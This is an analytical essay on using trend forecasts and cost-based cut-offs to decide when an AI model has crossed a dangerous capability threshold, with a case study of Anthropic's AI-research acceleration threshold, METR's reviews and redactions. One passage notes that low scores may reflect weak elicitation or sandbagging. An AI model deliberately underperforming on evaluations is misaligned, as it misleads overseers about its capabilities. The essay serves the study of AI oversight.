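Tests are noisy, but a developer can often reduce the noise by running more tasks. If a second batch of tasks, as large as the first, also returned 6, the crossing probability under the normal prior would rise to 0.19, and safeguards would be warranted under both priors. If it returned 0, the probability would be below 0.01 under both priors. The forecast is most useful when further testing would take too long or cost too much. But when a poor set-up lowers a model's score, a forecast below the threshold makes the underestimate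 worse.

The trend has a good average record. Only one of the thirteen record-setting models from o1-mini onwards fell outside a 95% interval based on its predecessors. But a threshold decision concerns the few models that might be dangerous, and the average record is weak evidence about those. Suppose one model in ten breaks from the trend, and the sizes of the breaks follow the wide component of the mixture. The trend then holds for 90% of all models, but for only about half of those that score above the threshold of 5 and about 15% of those whose true capability is above it.

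This objection is weaker when the forecast is close to the threshold. With a forecast of 4 instead of 0, about six in seven crossings would come from on-trend models. But that forecast would also do little to lower the alarm, reducing the crossing probability for a result of 6 only from 0.69 to 0.50. A trend prior lowers the alarm most when the threshold is far above the forecast, which is also when a crossing is most likely to mean that the trend has failed.

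A prior based on training compute can also underestimate progress that comes from other sources. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (October 2025) reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to 25% since the start of the year, and the best score on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam from about 5% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, so a forecast based on the size of those runs would probably have been too low.

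The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. A needless halt would be very expensive. In February 2026 the company replaced the rule with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If crossing a threshold leads only to closer monitoring, a false alarm does much less harm, and there is less reason to use a forecast to prevent one.

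### Deriving the cut-off from costs

The cost of each mistake determines how high the crossing probability must be before a developer should act. Let p be the crossing probability, C_false the cost of adding safeguards to a model below the threshold, and C_miss the cost of failing to add them to a model above it. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not adding them has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The developer should act when

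p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The cut-off is 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.05 if it is nineteen times as bad.

C_miss is the extra loss from not acting, which is less than the whole harm if safeguards are expensive or imperfect. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 20 units of harm without safeguards, and safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent half the harm. The total loss with safeguards is 11 units, so C_miss is 9 and the cut-off is 0.1. If the safeguards prevented all the harm, C_miss would be 19 and the cut-off would fall to 0.05, so better safeguards justify acting on weaker evidence.

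Nobody can estimate precisely how bad a miss or a false alarm would be, but the formula shows when the choice of prior matters. For a result of 6, the developer should add safeguards under the normal prior if a miss would be more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, and under the mixture if it would be more than about 4 times as bad. The two priors lead to different decisions only between those ratios. Someone who thinks a miss would be 50 times as bad should add safeguards under either prior.

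The ratio also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales and delay, while much of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. If the true ratio is nine but the developer counts only a third of the harm to others, it will use a ratio of about three and a cut-off of 0.25. It would then not act on a result of 6 under either prior.

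A developer can make the prior matter less by giving each response its own cut-off. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as needless monitoring but only four times as bad as a needless halt. The cut-offs are then 0.01 for monitoring and 0.2 for a halt. At a result of 6, both priors lead to monitoring but not a halt. The developer should fix these cut-offs before the test, because otherwise it could choose the least demanding response afterwards.

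### Who sets the prior

The party under assessment often supplies the forecast, and small changes to a forecast can change the decision. In the running example, raising the forecast by 0.4 points, or about ten days of progress at 14 points a year, lifts the crossing probability for a result of 6 from 0.08 to 0.1. Two analysts' forecasts could easily differ by more than this because they chose different starting dates for the trend line. A developer can therefore avoid an alarm without dishonesty by choosing one defensible trend line over another.

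Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's planned share sale could raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and its selling shareholders. Commercial stakes this large give outsiders good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to set the forecast, though they are not evidence that Anthropic has distorted one.

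One remedy is for an outside body to fix the prior before testing begins. Some forecasters already publish dates for dangerous capabilities. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, for example, predicted that AI could help experts develop novel biological weapons by late 2026, and novices by early 2028. A regulator could turn forecasts like these into a prior that the developer cannot change after seeing the model's score.

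An independent forecast can still be wrong. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected Anthropic's research to speed up substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. An outside body removes the conflict of interest, but it also needs a robust prior and access to data on unreleased models.

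AI companies usually attach conditions to the access they give outside reviewers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. They also report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. For METR's November work on research acceleration, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models.

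Anthropic's chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could record a forecast before a new model's first test.

Another remedy is a robust prior, which mixes the trend component with a wide component and makes an artificially low forecast much less useful to a developer. Suppose the result is 8 and the developer has lowered its forecast from 0 to −4. Under the normal prior, this lowers the crossing probability from 0.24 to 0.02. Under the mixture, it raises the probability from 0.61 to 0.90, because the lower forecast fits the result so badly that the trend component loses almost all its weight. The developer could still keep the probability low by giving the wide component a very small prior weight. For a result of 6, any prior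 weight below about 0.02 keeps the crossing probability under 0.1. An outside body that can control only one setting should therefore fix that prior weight.

### Letting expectations only raise concern

A stricter rule would let expectations raise the crossing probability but never lower it. The evaluator calculates the probability with and without the trend prior and uses the higher figure:

p = max(p_test alone, p_test and trend)

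When the forecast is below the threshold, as in the running example, this amounts to ignoring the forecast. The forecast matters when it is above the threshold and the test is reassuring. Suppose the trend predicts 7 and the model scores only 2. The test alone gives a crossing probability of 0.07, but combining it with the forecast gives 0.36. Under a cut-off of 0.1, the developer would have to add safeguards until it could explain the low score. This helps protect against weak elicitation and sandbagging, and an artificially low forecast can no longer cancel an alarm from the test.

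However, the rule raises more false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.1, it flags about a fifth of on-trend models in the running example, as a flat prior does. If one model in ten breaks from the trend, as the mixture assumes, and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the rule's average loss per model is equivalent to about 0.19 false alarms, compared with about 0.08 for the mixture's rule and 0.09 for the normal prior's. The comparison favours the mixture because it takes the mixture's own assumptions as true.

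The one-way rule becomes more attractive if the developer may have underestimated the harm of a miss. If the developer kept its cut-off at 0.1 but a miss was actually more than about thirty times as bad as a false alarm, the one-way rule would have the lowest expected loss of the three. It is a reasonable choice for the most severe thresholds, especially where the developer controls the forecast. For less severe thresholds, a robust prior that an outsider has fixed in advance avoids many false alarms and still lets strong evidence override it.

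Under a precautionary designation, the developer treats a model as if it had crossed the threshold while the evidence is still inconclusive, and can withdraw the designation if later tests justify it. OpenAI took a precautionary position when it could not rule out that Astra had moved from "High" to "Critical", and later tests confirmed the higher level. One confirmed case is not enough to estimate how often such a policy would raise false alarms.

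A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe, but its effect depends on how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose a developer rules out a crossing only when its probability is below 1%, which makes sense if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Without a prior, every score above about 0.35 in the running example would count as a possible crossing, and about 45% of on-trend models would score that high. The normal trend prior reduces that share to 11%. Halving the test's standard error reduces it to 12% without any prior, but requires about four times as many independent tasks. A developer that wants both a strict standard and few false alarms therefore needs either a forecast or much more precise tests.

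### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can also be met by expected progress that has not yet been measured. In 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and one for a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. The company has since revised both. According to Zinner, the current threshold is met either by a doubling in the pace of progress, observed or expected, or by a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

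A doubling means that Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline rate, not that its researchers become twice as productive. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the rough doubling in the pace of progress. Even if those ratings are accurate, experiments can take just as long to run and many ideas can still fail.

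The policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend be likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Unlike a one-way rule, the policy therefore allows expectations either to meet the threshold or to keep it from being met. If Anthropic expected progress to level off soon, it could conclude that a doubling it had already measured did not meet the threshold.

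METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not support it. A staff survey had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research.

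The August report, which covered the period up to 15 July, found that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less reassuring, with a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

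METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

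Those positions are compatible, but the difference matters because the cut-off depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Leaning against a crossing means thinking that its probability is below one half. A developer that treats this as a reason to wait is acting as if a miss were no worse than a false alarm. With a cut-off of 0.1, a probability of 0.3 or 0.4 would be enough to act on. The public statement that the factor was below 2 showed which side of the line Anthropic's best estimate was on, but not how likely a crossing was.

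METR's later estimate of 1.9 supports the same point. Treating its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution gives a chance of between about a third and a little over a half that the true multiple exceeds 2. The estimate covers only the growth in benchmark scores up to October, and does not measure how much of that growth was due to AI, which the policy also requires Anthropic to consider.

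### How the threshold came to be met

Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) dates the first public version of the share prospectus to 26 October and an amendment to 2 November. A second amendment followed on 10 November. The table combines Zinner's quotations from the filings with the other statements from those weeks.

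| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on acceleration or the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Share prospectus | Anthropic might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | A crossing by 15 July was plausible |
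| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible because the threshold partly concerns a rate of progress, which no single model has. One high score could also come from a one-time jump, so showing that the slope has doubled takes several models over several months.

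Suppose scores have been rising at a known rate of 14.8 points a year and then start rising twice as fast. The developer finishes a model every two months, and each score has a standard error of 2. After six months there are four models on the new trend, and the estimated ratio of the new rate to the old has a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.7. After a year there are seven models, and the interval narrows to about 1.7 to 2.3. Real differences between models would widen both intervals. A developer that waited for clear proof of a doubling would therefore spend most of a year beyond the threshold.

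Such measurements are also late because a model's benchmark scores can show faster progress only after the research that produced the model is finished. By then, a developer can already know that its next models are training well and that its staff are handing more work to AI. This knowledge is a good reason to treat the threshold as met based on expectations, before measurements show that it has been.

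A low cut-off would be harder to justify if meeting the threshold forced Anthropic to stop development. Under the policy, Anthropic instead plans to keep closer records of critical development work, use AI to search for threats from people and AI systems inside the company, do more security research and assess alignment regularly. Anthropic separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. A false alarm would therefore be far less disruptive than a halt, so a low cut-off is appropriate.

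Outsiders still cannot check the expectation. The filing omits the names of the future models, when Anthropic expects them and how much acceleration it expects from them. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain.

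The cause of the acceleration is equally hard to check. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought its models had been key to keeping the faster trends going. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but most of the reasoning behind that figure is also redacted. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on a question that helps decide whether the threshold has been met.

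Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". ETV Bharat quotes him as saying the analysis would cover Anthropic's position under its policy and new safety and security measures. When Zinner wrote a week later, Anthropic's newsroom and policy page had no separate announcement that the company had met the threshold.

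For outsiders to check the determination, that analysis would need to state the multiple Anthropic expects, the date by which Anthropic expects to reach that multiple, and the baseline for comparison. Anthropic could publish all three without revealing how it trains its models. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with the scores of later models, as they would with any other trend prior.
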